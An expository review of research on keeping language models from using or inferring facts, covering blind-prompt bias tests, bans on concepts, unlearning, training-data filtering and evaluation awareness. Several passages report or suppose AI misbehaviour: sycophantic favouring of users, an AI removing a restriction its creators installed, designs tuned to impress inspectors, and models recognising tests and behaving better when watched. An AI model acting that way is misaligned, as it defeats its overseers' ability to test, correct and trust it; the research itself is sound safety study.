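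These distances probably overstate the practical effect. At 5 logits, a model is already almost certain to say "yes", so a move to 14 barely changes the probability of that answer. The blind prompts also lacked the added instructions, so part of the distance may be a reaction to the new wording rather than to race or gender. Adding the same instructions to the blind prompts would have separated the two effects. The models also had to answer in one word, which left them no room to reason. Still, an assistant that can't predict its own blind answer about a scholarship is unlikely to predict which restaurant it would have chosen without reading Anna's emails.

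### Asking a copy that never saw the facts

People also struggle to disregard what they know. Someone who knows how a story ends tends to overestimate how predictable the ending was, and instructions to correct for this don't help much. Unlike a person, a language model can put the question to an identical copy that hasn't seen the facts.

Christian and Mazor gave GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B a tool that lets a model send a prompt to a fresh copy of itself, with no memory of the conversation, and get back the copy's answer. The models seldom used it. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 called the copy in 24% of cases and Qwen2.5-7B in 30%. When asked what they would have decided without knowing race and gender, they called it in 35% and 8% of cases, respectively. They almost never called it when simply told not to discriminate.

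The prompts the models wrote for the copy were also imperfect. GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender, but it left in a "he" or "she" in 18% to 33% of its calls, and Qwen2.5-7B did so in most of its calls. Sometimes a model left out the question, even though the copy couldn't see the rest of the conversation.

The researchers also wrote correctly redacted prompts themselves and gave the models the copy's reply, to see what they would do with a proper blind answer. Both models mostly followed it, which brought their answers closer to the blind ones than any other method did. Their answers also no longer significantly favoured any group.

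The copy helped less when the hidden fact was which side the user was on. Christian and Mazor wrote 60 disputes, between roommates for example, and showed the models both sides' accounts. GPT-4.1 favored a position by 9.34 logits more when it was the user's. When told not to be sycophantic, it overcorrected to 5.94 logits against the user. When given the verdict of a copy that was shown the two sides labeled only by letters, GPT-4.1 agreed with the copy 79% of the time (83% when the copy sided with the user and 76% when it didn't). For Qwen2.5-7B, the paper reports 85% agreement overall, which cannot be the average of its separate figures for the two kinds of case, 94% and 89%.

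Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic, because they favoured the user despite having an unbiased answer. That is a lot to infer from a difference of seven percentage points. The model could still see which side was the user's, which may have influenced its final choice as it had before. A more certain advantage of the method is that anyone can read the record of what the model sent to the copy, what came back and whether the model overruled it.

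For the dinner, the assistant could ask a copy to choose a restaurant for six people on Friday, one of whom wants no wine and no raw fish. The copy might suspect a pregnancy, but only as much as those two requests justify. Writing that prompt is hard. Race and gender appear in a few predictable words, and GPT-4.1 still missed some pronouns. No email mentions Anna's pregnancy, so the assistant has no word to delete. To leave out the right details, it would have to know what they imply together, unless it followed a fixed rule such as passing on only what guests have asked for.

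### What a ban puts into the model

An instruction to ignore signs of pregnancy also introduces the subject of pregnancy. Psychologists have studied a similar problem in people since the 1980s. In a well-known experiment, people who tried not to think of a white bear kept thinking of one. One explanation is that people have to keep checking for a thought in order to suppress it.

Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, looked for the same effect in three small open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They chose 17 concepts, including knives, passwords and white bears, and wrote 136 tasks, such as describing an arctic environment. Each task had five versions. One didn't bring up the concept, one asked the model to include it, and one told the model not to mention it. An indirect version banned the concept by describing it,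 for example as "a large white mammal living in arctic regions", and a control version banned something unrelated, such as flowers. They then used linear probes on the models' activations to estimate the probability that each concept was present.

Under the bans, the Llama model never used a forbidden word, but the concept was still easy to detect inside the model. In a middle layer, the average probe score was 0.26 when the prompt didn't bring up the concept, 0.83 when the prompt banned it and 0.90 when the prompt asked for it. The concept was slightly harder to detect after a ban than after a request, so this is not the full white bear effect, in which suppression would make it easier to detect.

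The score of 0.83 is not very surprising, because a prompt that says "Do not mention white bear" contains the words "white bear", and the researchers included the positions of those words in their averages. The same problem affects a result that looks more like the human effect. At the last position of the prompt, in an early layer, the banned concept scored 0.67 and the requested one only 0.37. But in the example prompts, the ban ends with the name of the concept, while the request ends with the word "description".

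The indirect version removes the concept's name, as the table shows. The scores are averages over all layers.

| Model | Concept absent | Description banned | Concept requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.14 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.71 |

So the probes were not just matching words. However, "a large white mammal that lives in the Arctic" clearly describes a polar bear, and a model that understands the instruction will represent something close to one. The control shows that a ban can convey a concept without naming it, but not that trying to avoid a concept causes a model to keep representing it.

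Ramnauth and Scassellati also report that the banned concepts influenced what the model wrote. With a ban on mentioning self-harm, for example, it often wrote about crisis management and safety planning. On average, though, the effect was tiny. The average score for how close a text was in meaning to the concept was 0.275 with no ban, 0.284 with a ban and 0.395 with a request for the concept. When the ban was on something unrelated, such as flowers instead of white bears, the score was 0.299, which is higher than with a ban on the concept itself. That comparison isn't quite fair, because about 12% of the texts under the unrelated ban named the concept outright. Even so, the scores are only weak evidence that banned concepts influence a model's writing.

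*Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) measured the probability that a model's next word would be one the prompt had forbidden. It tested nine open models, from the old GPT-2 Small to OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, on prompts that banned a word and then continued with up to 1,024 tokens of other text. In most models, the forbidden word was much more likely soon after the ban than after a long stretch of text. GPT-OSS-20B was the exception, with little or no such effect.

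Mann and colleagues interpret this as the ironic effect known from psychology. But models tend to repeat words they have just read, and this tendency fades with distance. A ban names the word, so the word's probability might have risen just as much after a sentence that recommended it. Their comparison with prompts that had no ban doesn't rule this out, because those prompts didn't name the word. They also measured probabilities, not the text the models produced, and several of the models hadn't been trained to follow instructions.

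Larger models show the milder pattern too. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked several versions of Anthropic's Claude to write a given sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". The word appeared in the activations in both cases, but less strongly when the models were told not to think about it. Lindsey measured activations only over the sentence the model wrote, which had nothing to do with the word, so this is better evidence than the probes that a forbidden concept persists after the instruction. The result also shows that models have some, but limited, control over what they represent.

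None of these experiments tested an inference. Nobody has shown that banning pregnancy as a topic makes an assistant more likely to connect Anna's three threads, though this would be easy to test. Until someone does, it seems sensible to tell an assistant what to use rather than what to ignore. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) supports this with results from a different task, in which a model sees an answer and writes reasoning that leads to it. Telling the model not to reveal the answer made its reasoning depend on the answer more, and giving it a plan for the structure of the reasoning worked better. Like that plan, the instruction "Choose a restaurant using only the date, the headcount, the budget and the guests' requests" tells the assistant what to do, and it doesn't mention pregnancy.

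### Characters who know too much

The most recent evidence is also the most encouraging. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026), a language model speaks for a character in a game. The prompt contains everything that happens in the scene, including things the character can't hear, see or understand. In one scene, two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is hidden in the warehouse. The character doesn't speak Spanish, and a companion asks him or her what the mechanics said.

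A model might say "warehouse" because it knows or because it guesses. Zhang therefore wrote every scene in two versions that differ only in the hidden fact. In the second version, it might be a glove in the basement. The measure is

net use = share of replies that name the scene's own fact − share that name the other version's fact

Guesses are equally likely to match either version, so they cancel out. A model that always reveals the fact scores 100 points, and one that ignores it scores about zero.

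Eleven open-weight models, none above 40 billion parameters, did badly, averaging 67 points when the character didn't know the language and 72 when the speech was out of earshot. In one reply, a model claimed not to understand a word and then mentioned an envelope and a parking lot. Most of the models gave the right answer when asked separately what the character could hear and understand, so they had the information they needed to stay in character.

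The failure also affected the models' choices. In a second set of scenes, four of the models had to choose between two places for the character to search. Changing the hidden fact to point to one place made them 49 to 63 percentage points more likely to choose it. The same kind of influence would change the choice of restaurant for Anna without anyone mentioning her pregnancy.

The table gives net use when the companion asks what was said. For the last column, Zhang started with a short prompt about speech out of earshot, then replaced its general instructions, character description, layout and question with those of the first experiment.

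| Model | Unknown language | Out of earshot | Short prompt → changed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 open-weight models (average) | 82 | 87 | 64 → 97 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71 | 78 | 6 → 67 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 26 | 8 | 0.5 → 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 | 9 | 0 → 21 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2 | 2 | 0 → 1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 1 | 0 | 0 → 0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.2 | 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 → 0 |

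Five of the six proprietary models almost never revealed what the character couldn't know. In about 99% of cases they did repeat speech that the character could understand, so they weren't simply refusing to talk. They could also translate the hidden speech when asked. A capable model can therefore understand a fact in its input and keep it out of what it says. These models did clearly better than the older ones in the other experiments, so a general claim that instructions can't work looks out of date.

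Size alone doesn't explain the difference. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is large but leaked almost as much as the small models. Within Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, net use rose from 14 points in the smallest model to 83 in a 9-billion-parameter model. The proprietary developers may have trained their models to respect this kind of boundary, perhaps while teaching them to protect confidential instructions, but the experiment can't confirm this.

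More reasoning helped some models. Raising Claude Sonnet 5.5's reasoning effort from low to high reduced its net use for an unknown language from 26 points to 3. In the same situation, letting seven open-weight models reason made no difference on average, and one of them, GLM-4.7-Flash, got worse, rising from 63 points to 89.

Good behaviour also depended on details that should not have mattered. Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, scored 0 points on the short prompt and 62 when only the layout of the scene's data changed. A new character description alone raised Qwen3.8-27B's score from 9 to 68. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 to 21 only when several features changed together. A developer who tested one of these models with a single prompt format could easily conclude that it was safe. In Zhang's tests, only removing the inaccessible facts from the prompt brought the open models' average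 score down to zero.

The proprietary models' good results show less than the table suggests. Replies were scored by whether they named a hidden object or place, and these models did not take the search test. An assistant could pass and still reveal a fact through its choices, as GPT-6.1 Sol sometimes did in Huang and colleagues' *InferPriv* test.

Each hidden fact in the game is also a single event in the prompt, which specifies, directly or through a list of languages, whether the character can perceive and understand it. In the inbox, by contrast, the evidence of Anna's pregnancy is spread across three emails that the assistant is allowed to read, and none of them marks the conclusion as off limits.

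## Can knowledge be removed so that a model cannot work it out again?

If a model is told to ignore a fact, it still has the fact and may use it anyway. A developer could instead remove the fact after training or leave it out of the training data. In either case, a capable model can often deduce the missing fact from the facts it still has.

### The basement and the number 333

In a short wiki entry, *Epistemic exclusion*, Yudkowsky (2015) imagined an AI that does not model some chosen part of reality, or models it only in a restricted way that rules out the best possible predictions. If the AI can rewrite itself, it should also not want to lift the restriction.

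One of Yudkowsky's examples is an AI that predicts everything in the world very well except what is in your basement. Suppose the basement contains a pump that switches on after heavy rain. The AI sees the house's electricity use jump and water run out of a pipe into the garden. To predict the next electricity bill, it will come to represent something that draws power when the ground is wet and pushes water outside. That representation stands in for the pump, even though the AI has no model labelled "basement". He expected many simple designs to fail in this way, because the stand-in improves the AI's predictions about everything outside the basement.

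His other example is a very good mathematician who must never learn whether 333 is a prime number. This mathematician could not safely multiply 3 by 111. Nor could they use "casting out nines", since the digits of 333 add up to 9 and any such number is divisible by 9. Banning one fact therefore also restricts ordinary multiplication and a test that works for every whole number.

The dinner assistant could get around an exclusion in the same way. If its designers somehow stopped it from modelling pregnancy but still wanted every guest to eat well, it might form a category of guests who avoid wine, raw fish and unpasteurised cheese for several months. Anna would be in that category even though the word "pregnant" appeared nowhere.

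Yudkowsky conceded that a practical exclusion might not have to be this strict. People who want one usually want to avoid a particular danger, and a partial exclusion may be enough for that. They rarely need an AI that knows nothing about one subject and as much as possible about every other. But he wrote that nobody had yet investigated how to build an exclusion that a self-modifying AI would keep.

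### Reasons not to model people

Yudkowsky had more exotic dangers in mind than an AI revealing someone's pregnancy. A related entry on Arbital, a wiki about AI alignment, describes a "behaviorist genie", an AI that understands objects and technology but models minds only crudely. An AI that simulated people in great detail might create simulations that can suffer, and one that understood its programmers well could manipulate them. The entry also suggests that an AI should not model distant superintelligences (hypothetical AIs elsewhere in the universe), because reasoning about them might give them some influence over it.

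Some of these exclusions are harder than others because more depends on the excluded subject. Nobody has observed an alien civilisation, so leaving aliens out should not damage the rest of an AI's picture of the world. But people affect almost everything on Earth, so the builders of a behaviorist genie would have to detect every attempt to model a person or anything people had influenced.

In a comment on the entry, the AI researcher Paul Christiano said the idea wasn't worth much thought yet because it was unlikely to matter. He doubted that anyone would give up so much usefulness for safety, or that doing so would make the problem much easier. If an AI seemed safe until it started thinking about people, he would take that as a sign of a deeper fault that would cause trouble some other way.

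*Thoughts on Human Models*, a 2019 forum post by Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant, makes a more practical case for avoiding models of people. Suppose human inspectors check an AI's design for a new city's transport system. A design that looks good to them probably is good if the AI knows nothing about people, but if the AI has a model of what people approve of, the design may look good because the AI used that model to predict what would pass.

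To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 10% of the designs an AI might produce are good, and all of these look good to the inspectors. If 5% of the bad designs also look good, a design that passes inspection is good with probability 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 · 0.05), or about 69%. If the AI has learned what impresses inspectors and half of its bad designs look good, the probability falls to about 18%, even though the inspectors are just as careful.

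Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about bugs. If a programming error reversed the goal of an AI built to solve puzzles, the AI would merely fail at puzzles. The same error in an AI built around a detailed model of human preferences might make it pursue exactly what people most want to avoid. Kumar and Garrabrant admit, though, that human models are hard to do without. A transport system is for people, so the task of designing one contains information about them, and even abstract puzzles contain traces of whoever set them. Human oversight adds more, since every correction is evidence about what the person making it wants.

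They suggest that an AI trained in a computer-generated world is less likely to develop models of humans than one trained on human text and video. Today's language models are trained on human text, so developers can no longer realistically exclude all knowledge of human minds, though they can still leave out narrower subjects.

*For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation*, a later forum post, argues that even the exclusion of distant superintelligences would not last. In its scenario, a very capable AI notices that its thinking stops whenever it considers such minds. It guesses that its creators installed the block to protect it, but removes the block to be safe, because a hostile superintelligence posing as the creators could have installed the same one. The post concludes that builders should instead make the AI able to think about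 such minds without coming under their influence, though its author admits to having no idea how to do this.

This is one imagined case, and it assumes that the AI can rewrite itself and that distant minds are a real threat. A more modest version of the argument, that a gap in what a system knows can itself be informative, applies more widely. For example, an AI that can predict every room of a house except one has reason to think that somebody hid that room.

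### Removing a fact and what implies it

Experiments on existing models deal with much smaller exclusions, often a single fact. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, used invented families. Suppose a model must forget that Wyatt Ross is Camila Flores's child. If it still knows that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross and that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross, anyone who gets those two facts out of the model can put the third back together. Wu and colleagues call the removal of the target alone superficial unlearning. Deep unlearning of a fact k requires that

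k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R)

Here K is everything the model knew, U is what the unlearning method removed, and R is a set of rules. Ω is the deductive closure, so the formula means that k no longer follows from the remaining facts.

Often, different sets of facts could be removed to stop a model from deducing the target. If the two facts about Xavier were the only support, removing the target and either one of them would be enough. Wu and colleagues therefore look for minimal sets, in which restoring any one fact would make the target deducible again. A method's recall is the share of a minimal set that it removed, calculated for whichever minimal set gives the highest share. Removing only the target in this example would give a recall of 0.5. A method's accuracy is the share of all other facts that the model still knows.

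The test data contained 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 invented people, with 48 rules for deducing one relationship from others. The researchers trained four language models on the data, the largest with 8 billion parameters, and then used four unlearning methods to remove 55 facts, one at a time. Gradient ascent, the simplest method, runs training in reverse, which makes the correct answer less likely.

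No method achieved both a recall and an accuracy of 0.8. In the best case, gradient ascent on Llama-2-7B reached a recall of 0.8 but lost 23% of the facts it should have kept. Removing only the target was much easier, and gradient ascent did it with little loss. Most of the damage was to related knowledge. On the two larger models, gradient ascent kept more than 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family relationships.

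A recall of 0.8 is also a lenient standard because, by the definition of a minimal set, any recall below 1 means that the target still follows from what the model knows. On the other hand, some of the rules are too strong. One states that if Camila's husband is Wyatt's father, then Wyatt is Camila's child, which is false if she is his stepmother. Many of the "deductions" are only good guesses, and outside an invented family it is harder to decide which guesses unlearning must prevent.

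The measure covers only whether the conclusion is available, not whether the model would ever form it.

### Cutting the cheapest facts

The models in that experiment are old, and the unlearning methods tried to remove only the target fact. In *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) work out which other facts support the target before choosing what to remove. In their example from the Harry Potter novels, a model that has forgotten that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings may still know who their parents are.

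The method asks the model about Ron, then about everyone connected with Ron, and so on until it reaches Ginny. It also reads the model's middle layers for names that are active there but absent from the answers. Including these unstated names increased the number of valid paths by 66% on Gemma4-31B and by 18% on Qwen3.5-27B. A language model then checks whether the facts along each path support the target, and the method discards the paths that fail.

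The next step is to find a minimum cut. Of all the sets of facts whose removal would break every path, this is the one in which the model has the lowest total confidence. The facts below come from the story, and the confidences are invented.

| Supporting fact | Link | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Arthur is Ron's father | Ron–Arthur | 0.9 |
| Arthur is Ginny's father | Arthur–Ginny | 0.7 |
| Molly is Ron's mother | Ron–Molly | 0.9 |
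| Molly is Arthur's wife | Molly–Arthur | 0.8 |
| Fred is Ron's brother | Ron–Fred | 0.8 |
| Ginny is Fred's sister | Fred–Ginny | 0.5 |

Three paths lead from Ron to Ginny: through Arthur, through Molly and then Arthur, and through Fred. Removing all six facts, with a total weight of 4.6, would break all three paths. Removing the three facts about Ron, with a total weight of 2.6, would also work. The minimum cut has a total weight of 1.2 and removes "Arthur is Ginny's father", which lies on two of the paths, and "Ginny is Fred's sister". The model forgets those two facts and the target, and keeps the other four.

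Wang and colleagues targeted the 100 facts with the most supporting paths in each model and tried five unlearning methods. They scored forgetting from 0 (every path as strong as before) to 1 (every path broken). A path counts as broken if the model gets any fact on it wrong. They also checked how many answers about nearby facts stayed the same, and gave the models a general reasoning test. The table shows averages over the five methods.

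| Model and what it had to forget | Forgetting | Nearby answers unchanged | Reasoning test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, before unlearning | 0 | 100% | 90% |
| Targets only | 0.76 | 89% | 89% |
| Targets and all supporting facts | 0.95 | 67% | 88% |
| Targets and minimum cut | 0.92 | 79% | 89% |
| Gemma4-31B, before unlearning | 0 | 100% | 81% |
| Targets only | 0.41 | 92% | 76% |
| Targets and all supporting facts | 0.80 | 39% | 29% |
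| Targets and minimum cut | 0.63 | 90% | 70% |

Removing only the minimum cut made Qwen forget almost as much as removing all the supporting facts, with less damage to nearby knowledge. On Gemma, removing all the supporting facts badly damaged the model, and with two of the methods its reasoning score fell to zero. The perfect forgetting scores in those cases mean little, because a model that can't reason at all would fail the forgetting test anyway. Removing only the minimum cut avoided the collapse but left more than a third of the support in place.

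Qwen's score of 0.76 for removing only the targets is surprisingly high, since this method doesn't try to remove the supporting facts. This is probably because unlearning is imprecise and also damages knowledge close to its target. When the researchers used a lighter form of training that changes far fewer numbers in the model, the average score for removing only the targets was slightly below zero, which means the supporting paths had become a little stronger. Using the minimum cut raised that average to only about 0.35.

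The method can cut only the paths it finds. Its search found at least one valid path for 93% of the targets on Gemma and 96% on Qwen, but a search of a reference map built from the novels found about twice as many paths on Gemma. Forgetting also became harder as the list of targets grew. On Qwen, the average score was 0.99 for 50 targets, 0.92 for 100 and 0.73 for 200. Making a model forget everything about thousands of people would involve far more than 200 targets.

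Removing facts also works better for family trees than for Anna's inbox. Family relationships are deduced in a chain, so removing one fact can break the deduction. Anna's wine, cheese and scan are each separate evidence that she is pregnant. Suppose the three clues are independent and equally strong, and that together they raise the probability of pregnancy from 10% to 90%. Removing one lowers it only to about 68%, and removing two leaves it at about 32%. A designer would have to remove all three or decide what level of suspicion is acceptable.

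### Asking in a roundabout way

Wang and colleagues measured whether the supporting facts remained. Another test of unlearning is to ask questions that the model can answer only by using the forgotten fact. For example, a model that has forgotten someone's country of citizenship might still name the continent.

Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, wrote six kinds of indirect question and used them to test six unlearning methods on three models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Their score for forgetting is

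1 − (accuracy after unlearning / accuracy before)

If a model's accuracy falls from 80% to 20%, the score is 75%. The score is negative if accuracy rises. The table gives the average over all 18 combinations of model and method.

| Question | Example of the reasoning | Average forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Recall the fact itself | 44% |
| Overlapping conditions | Find what two descriptions have in common | 53% |
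| Another name | Apply a fact about someone to their alias | 47% |
| Chain | From person to country, from country to continent | 43% |
| Elimination | Rule out the other candidates | 39% |
| General rule | Apply a rule to a particular case | 36% |
| Working backwards | The consequence is false, so the premise is too | 34% |

Indirect questions don't always expose more than direct ones. On average, the models did worse after unlearning on questions about overlapping conditions than on direct questions. But some methods' scores varied widely by question type. On Qwen3-14B, a method called PALU scored 80% on direct questions and about −1% on questions that required working backwards. On Llama-3.1-8B, two other methods that edit the model by different means scored 72% and 59% on direct questions, but both scored only about 27% on questions that required working backwards. A developer who asked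 only direct questions would have badly misjudged all three methods.

A high unlearning score on indirect questions does not prove that the fact is gone either, because a model will also fail them if unlearning has damaged its ability to reason, as it did with Gemma. The score of 44% on direct questions shows that these methods often left much of the target knowledge available without any deduction.

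### Leaving the subject out of training

If knowledge is hard to remove from a model, a developer can try to keep it out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch after filtering out biology that might help someone make a weapon. A program first searched the text for suspicious terms. The strictest version of the filter dropped every document with at least two of them, about 8% of the documents in the main training set. In a milder version, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents from the last stage of training and restored the harmless ones. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

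The researchers used an existing multiple-choice test of related knowledge, but a program that always picks the longest of the four answers gets 46% right on it. So they kept only the questions that other models could not answer from the options alone, and also ran a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. Their scores on general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension did not fall noticeably.

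The models also remained largely ignorant of the subject after further training on about 300 million tokens of text about it, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. In an earlier experiment, a model identified Paris from its distances to other cities, but these models did not piece the missing knowledge together from what remained. This is probably because the filter was crude and removed the whole subject, along with much harmless text nearby, rather than just a few key facts.

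However, the filtered models could still understand and use the missing knowledge when someone supplied it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the models did well on them when the prompt included the abstract. An assistant that can search the web could find such a passage itself. A different safeguard, which trains a model to scramble its internal processing of a subject, did make it harder for the models to use the supplied text.

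Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, later removed medical knowledge by filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents. This reduced medical ability by the same amount but did less harm to other abilities. It also worked better on larger models. After filtering, the largest needed 7,000 times as much computing power to learn the medical material. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also actively suppressed medical knowledge while the model trained on filtered text. To catch up with an unfiltered model, a billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much medical text as one trained with filtering alone.

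The results are less encouraging for protein language models, which learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that filtering can be reversed with relatively few resources in the models it covers, and recommends other safeguards, such as limits on who can use a model. So the durability that O'Brien and colleagues found for one subject in text may not hold for other kinds of data.

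Developers also filter personal information. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing types of personal data that training did not need and scrubbing sensitive identifying details from the whole training set. This keeps a model from memorising those details, but it has little effect on what the model can infer about someone whose emails it reads later, because the inference relies on general knowledge and the emails.

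### Training without names

*Knowledgeless Language Models* (Cohen, Lechtenbörger et al., 2026) tested a more radical version of the same idea by replacing the names of people, places, organisations, products and events in the training text with placeholders such as PERSON184. Each placeholder stays the same within a document but means nothing outside it. A model trained on this text can learn how biographies are written without learning anyone's birthplace. When the model is used, software replaces the names in the question and restores them in the answer.

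The researchers trained pairs of models, one on the original text and one on the text without names, and kept everything else the same. These results are for the largest pair, with 3 billion parameters. LAMA tests short facts, and SQuAD contains questions about passages from Wikipedia.

| Test | Standard model | Trained without names |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA, from memory | 40.3% | 3.8% |
| LAMA, with text supplied | 46.8% | 49.8% |
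| SQuAD, from memory | 39.7% | 1.9% |
| SQuAD, with text supplied | 50.5% | 53.9% |
| Everyday common sense | 40.8% | 45.5% |

At every size, the models trained without names answered less than 4% of questions correctly from memory, but they did better than the standard models when they had a text to read. They also made better use of a search tool. In one comparison, on questions that people had typed into Google, a model trained without names searched 56% of the time and gave unsupported answers 13% of the time. The matching standard model searched 41% of the time and gave unsupported answers 22% of the time. This is useful in an assistant, which should generally rely on the documents it has rather than on half-remembered facts.

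Training without names did not reduce general ability in these tests. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, a model with a billion parameters averaged 65.8% when trained without names and 64.4% when trained normally. The model trained without names did slightly worse on one task, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. But all of these models are tiny by current standards, and the researchers trained them on at most 20 billion tokens. Meta's original version of the billion-parameter model, which was trained on far more text, scored 68.5%. Nobody yet knows how training without names would affect a leading model, which users expect to know facts such as who wrote *Hamlet*.

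Removing names worked much better from the start of training than afterward. Continuing to train a standard model on text without names lowered its accuracy from memory only from 34% to 28%, while training without names from the beginning lowered it to 3%. Replacing only half of the names from the beginning left it at 21%, so the replacement also has to be thorough.

Even the full method left some information about people. The software that finds names missed 10% to 13% of them. A description, such as a president's number and place of birth, can identify someone without a name, and the researchers left in pronouns, which reveal gender. A linear probe could still identify the person or thing a passage described 52% of the time, compared with 78% for the standard model. Some of that accuracy may come from what the probe learned in its own training rather than from information left in the model.

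If such a model booked the dinner, the software would replace Anna's name with the placeholder PERSON12. The model would still read the same three clues, and from those alone it could infer that she was pregnant. To prevent that by filtering, developers would have to remove the general knowledge that pregnant women avoid wine and unpasteurised cheese, and the assistant could then no longer warn a pregnant user about the cheese.

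## Can a model be kept from concluding that it is being tested?

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test rather than in ordinary use, is the best-studied conclusion that developers would like a model not to reach. The conclusion is usually true and intrudes on nobody's privacy, but it can make the test worthless. Suppose a model would delete incriminating files in 10% of the real cases where it had the chance. If it recognises 80% of its developers' tests and always behaves well in those, the developers will see it delete files in only 2% of tests and underestimate the real rate by a factor of five.

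Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, has already affected what developers publish. Willison (2025) quotes the system card (a developer's report on a new model) for Claude Haiku 4.5, in which Anthropic declined to give full results for scenarios that tempt a model to commit blackmail or murder. The model had often written that the scenarios looked like tests, and Anthropic expected that it had recognised others without saying so. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside group that tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, could not rule out that evaluation awareness partly explained the model's low rate of deception. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an evaluator that refused to give any verdict on a leading model because of evaluation awareness. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an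 absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable, and says that readers should weigh that absence against the findings on evaluation awareness.

Telling a model to ignore the possibility of a test would bring up the subject, as other prohibitions do. Researchers have therefore looked in models' activations for the conclusion that a test is under way, and tried to suppress it there.

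### A distinction that models rarely mention

Heidari and colleagues studied six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They built a linear probe for each from 16 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair set the same task, but one said that the model was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. The average difference between the activations gives a direction v, and the probe scores a new prompt by how far its activation a points that way:

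v = average of (a for real user − a for evaluator)

score = a · v / ‖v‖

The lower the score, the more the activation resembles those from the evaluator prompts.

The researchers tested the probes on 100 prompts from real ChatGPT conversations and 100 from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict what they believe. In each model, the AUROC at the best layer was above 0.7, meaning the probe rated a random benchmark prompt as more test-like than a random real one more than 70% of the time. Random directions stayed near 0.5. But 0.7 is modest for the best of dozens of layers, and the probe did worse than chance at several layers, particularly in the Olmo models.

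The models rarely mentioned being tested. Each answered 1,000 MASK prompts three times, and GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, graded how clearly each output showed awareness of being tested.

| Model | No sign of awareness | Weak or ambiguous | Explicit, or changed the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 94.6% | 5.3% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.7% | 5.2% | 0.1% |
| Olmo3-7B | 96.8% | 3.0% | 0.2% |
| Olmo3-32B | 93.9% | 6.0% | 0.1% |
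| Gemma4-31B | 98.7% | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| Nemotron3-49B | 99.8% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Even the ambiguous outputs may suggest more awareness than the models had. In one, the model playing a spokesperson guessed that a reporter was repeating a question to test its confidence. This guess was about the story rather than about an AI evaluation.

On the other hand, the grader had instructions to choose the lower category when in doubt. With looser instructions and a scale from 0 to 100, it found some awareness in 57% to 67% of outputs from the Olmo models that had been trained as assistants. The researchers then read 80 outputs from four models that scored highly under the loose grading and zero under the strict grading. Only four of those outputs mentioned a test, and most of the others just discussed the role the model had to play.

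Rates of evaluation awareness can be much higher in leading models. The news site Forkast reports that Apollo Research, using different tests, found it in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort.

The probe scores and the grades were only weakly related. Their rank correlation, which can range from −1 to 1, stayed between −0.19 and 0.19, and their mutual information stayed below 0.06 bits. In four of the six models, the best of ten random directions correlated with the grades more strongly than the probe did.

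This is weaker evidence than it appears of a split between what a model recognizes and what it says. Every prompt in the comparison came from the benchmark, so the probe's ability to tell benchmarks from real conversations could not help. The grades also hardly varied. Each of Nemotron's grades contains only about 0.02 bits of information, so even a perfect probe could not have shared more information than that with them.

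The distinction between tests and ordinary use appears early in training. For the two Olmo models, Heidari and colleagues examined both the base model, which has only learned to predict text, and later versions trained to act as assistants. The probe already separated test prompts from ordinary ones in the base models. It separated them better after the first stage of assistant training, and its direction hardly changed after that. In the larger model, the share of outputs with any sign of awareness of being tested rose from 0.9% in the base version to 6.1% in the final version.

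A base model probably learned to tell exam questions from casual requests because they lead to different kinds of text. It cannot have learned this in order to pass tests, because it has had no training that rewards good behaviour under test. Developers who changed only the later stages of training would therefore be trying to remove an ability the model already had.

### Belief or format?

A probe that separates benchmark prompts from real conversations may only be detecting their format. Benchmark questions tend to be tidy, self-contained and formal, while chatbot users make typos and leave things out. Heidari and colleagues acknowledge that their two sets of prompts differ in topic, style and length, but argue that the probe probably doesn't depend on these features because the pairs of texts used to build it differ only in whether they mention a user or an evaluator.

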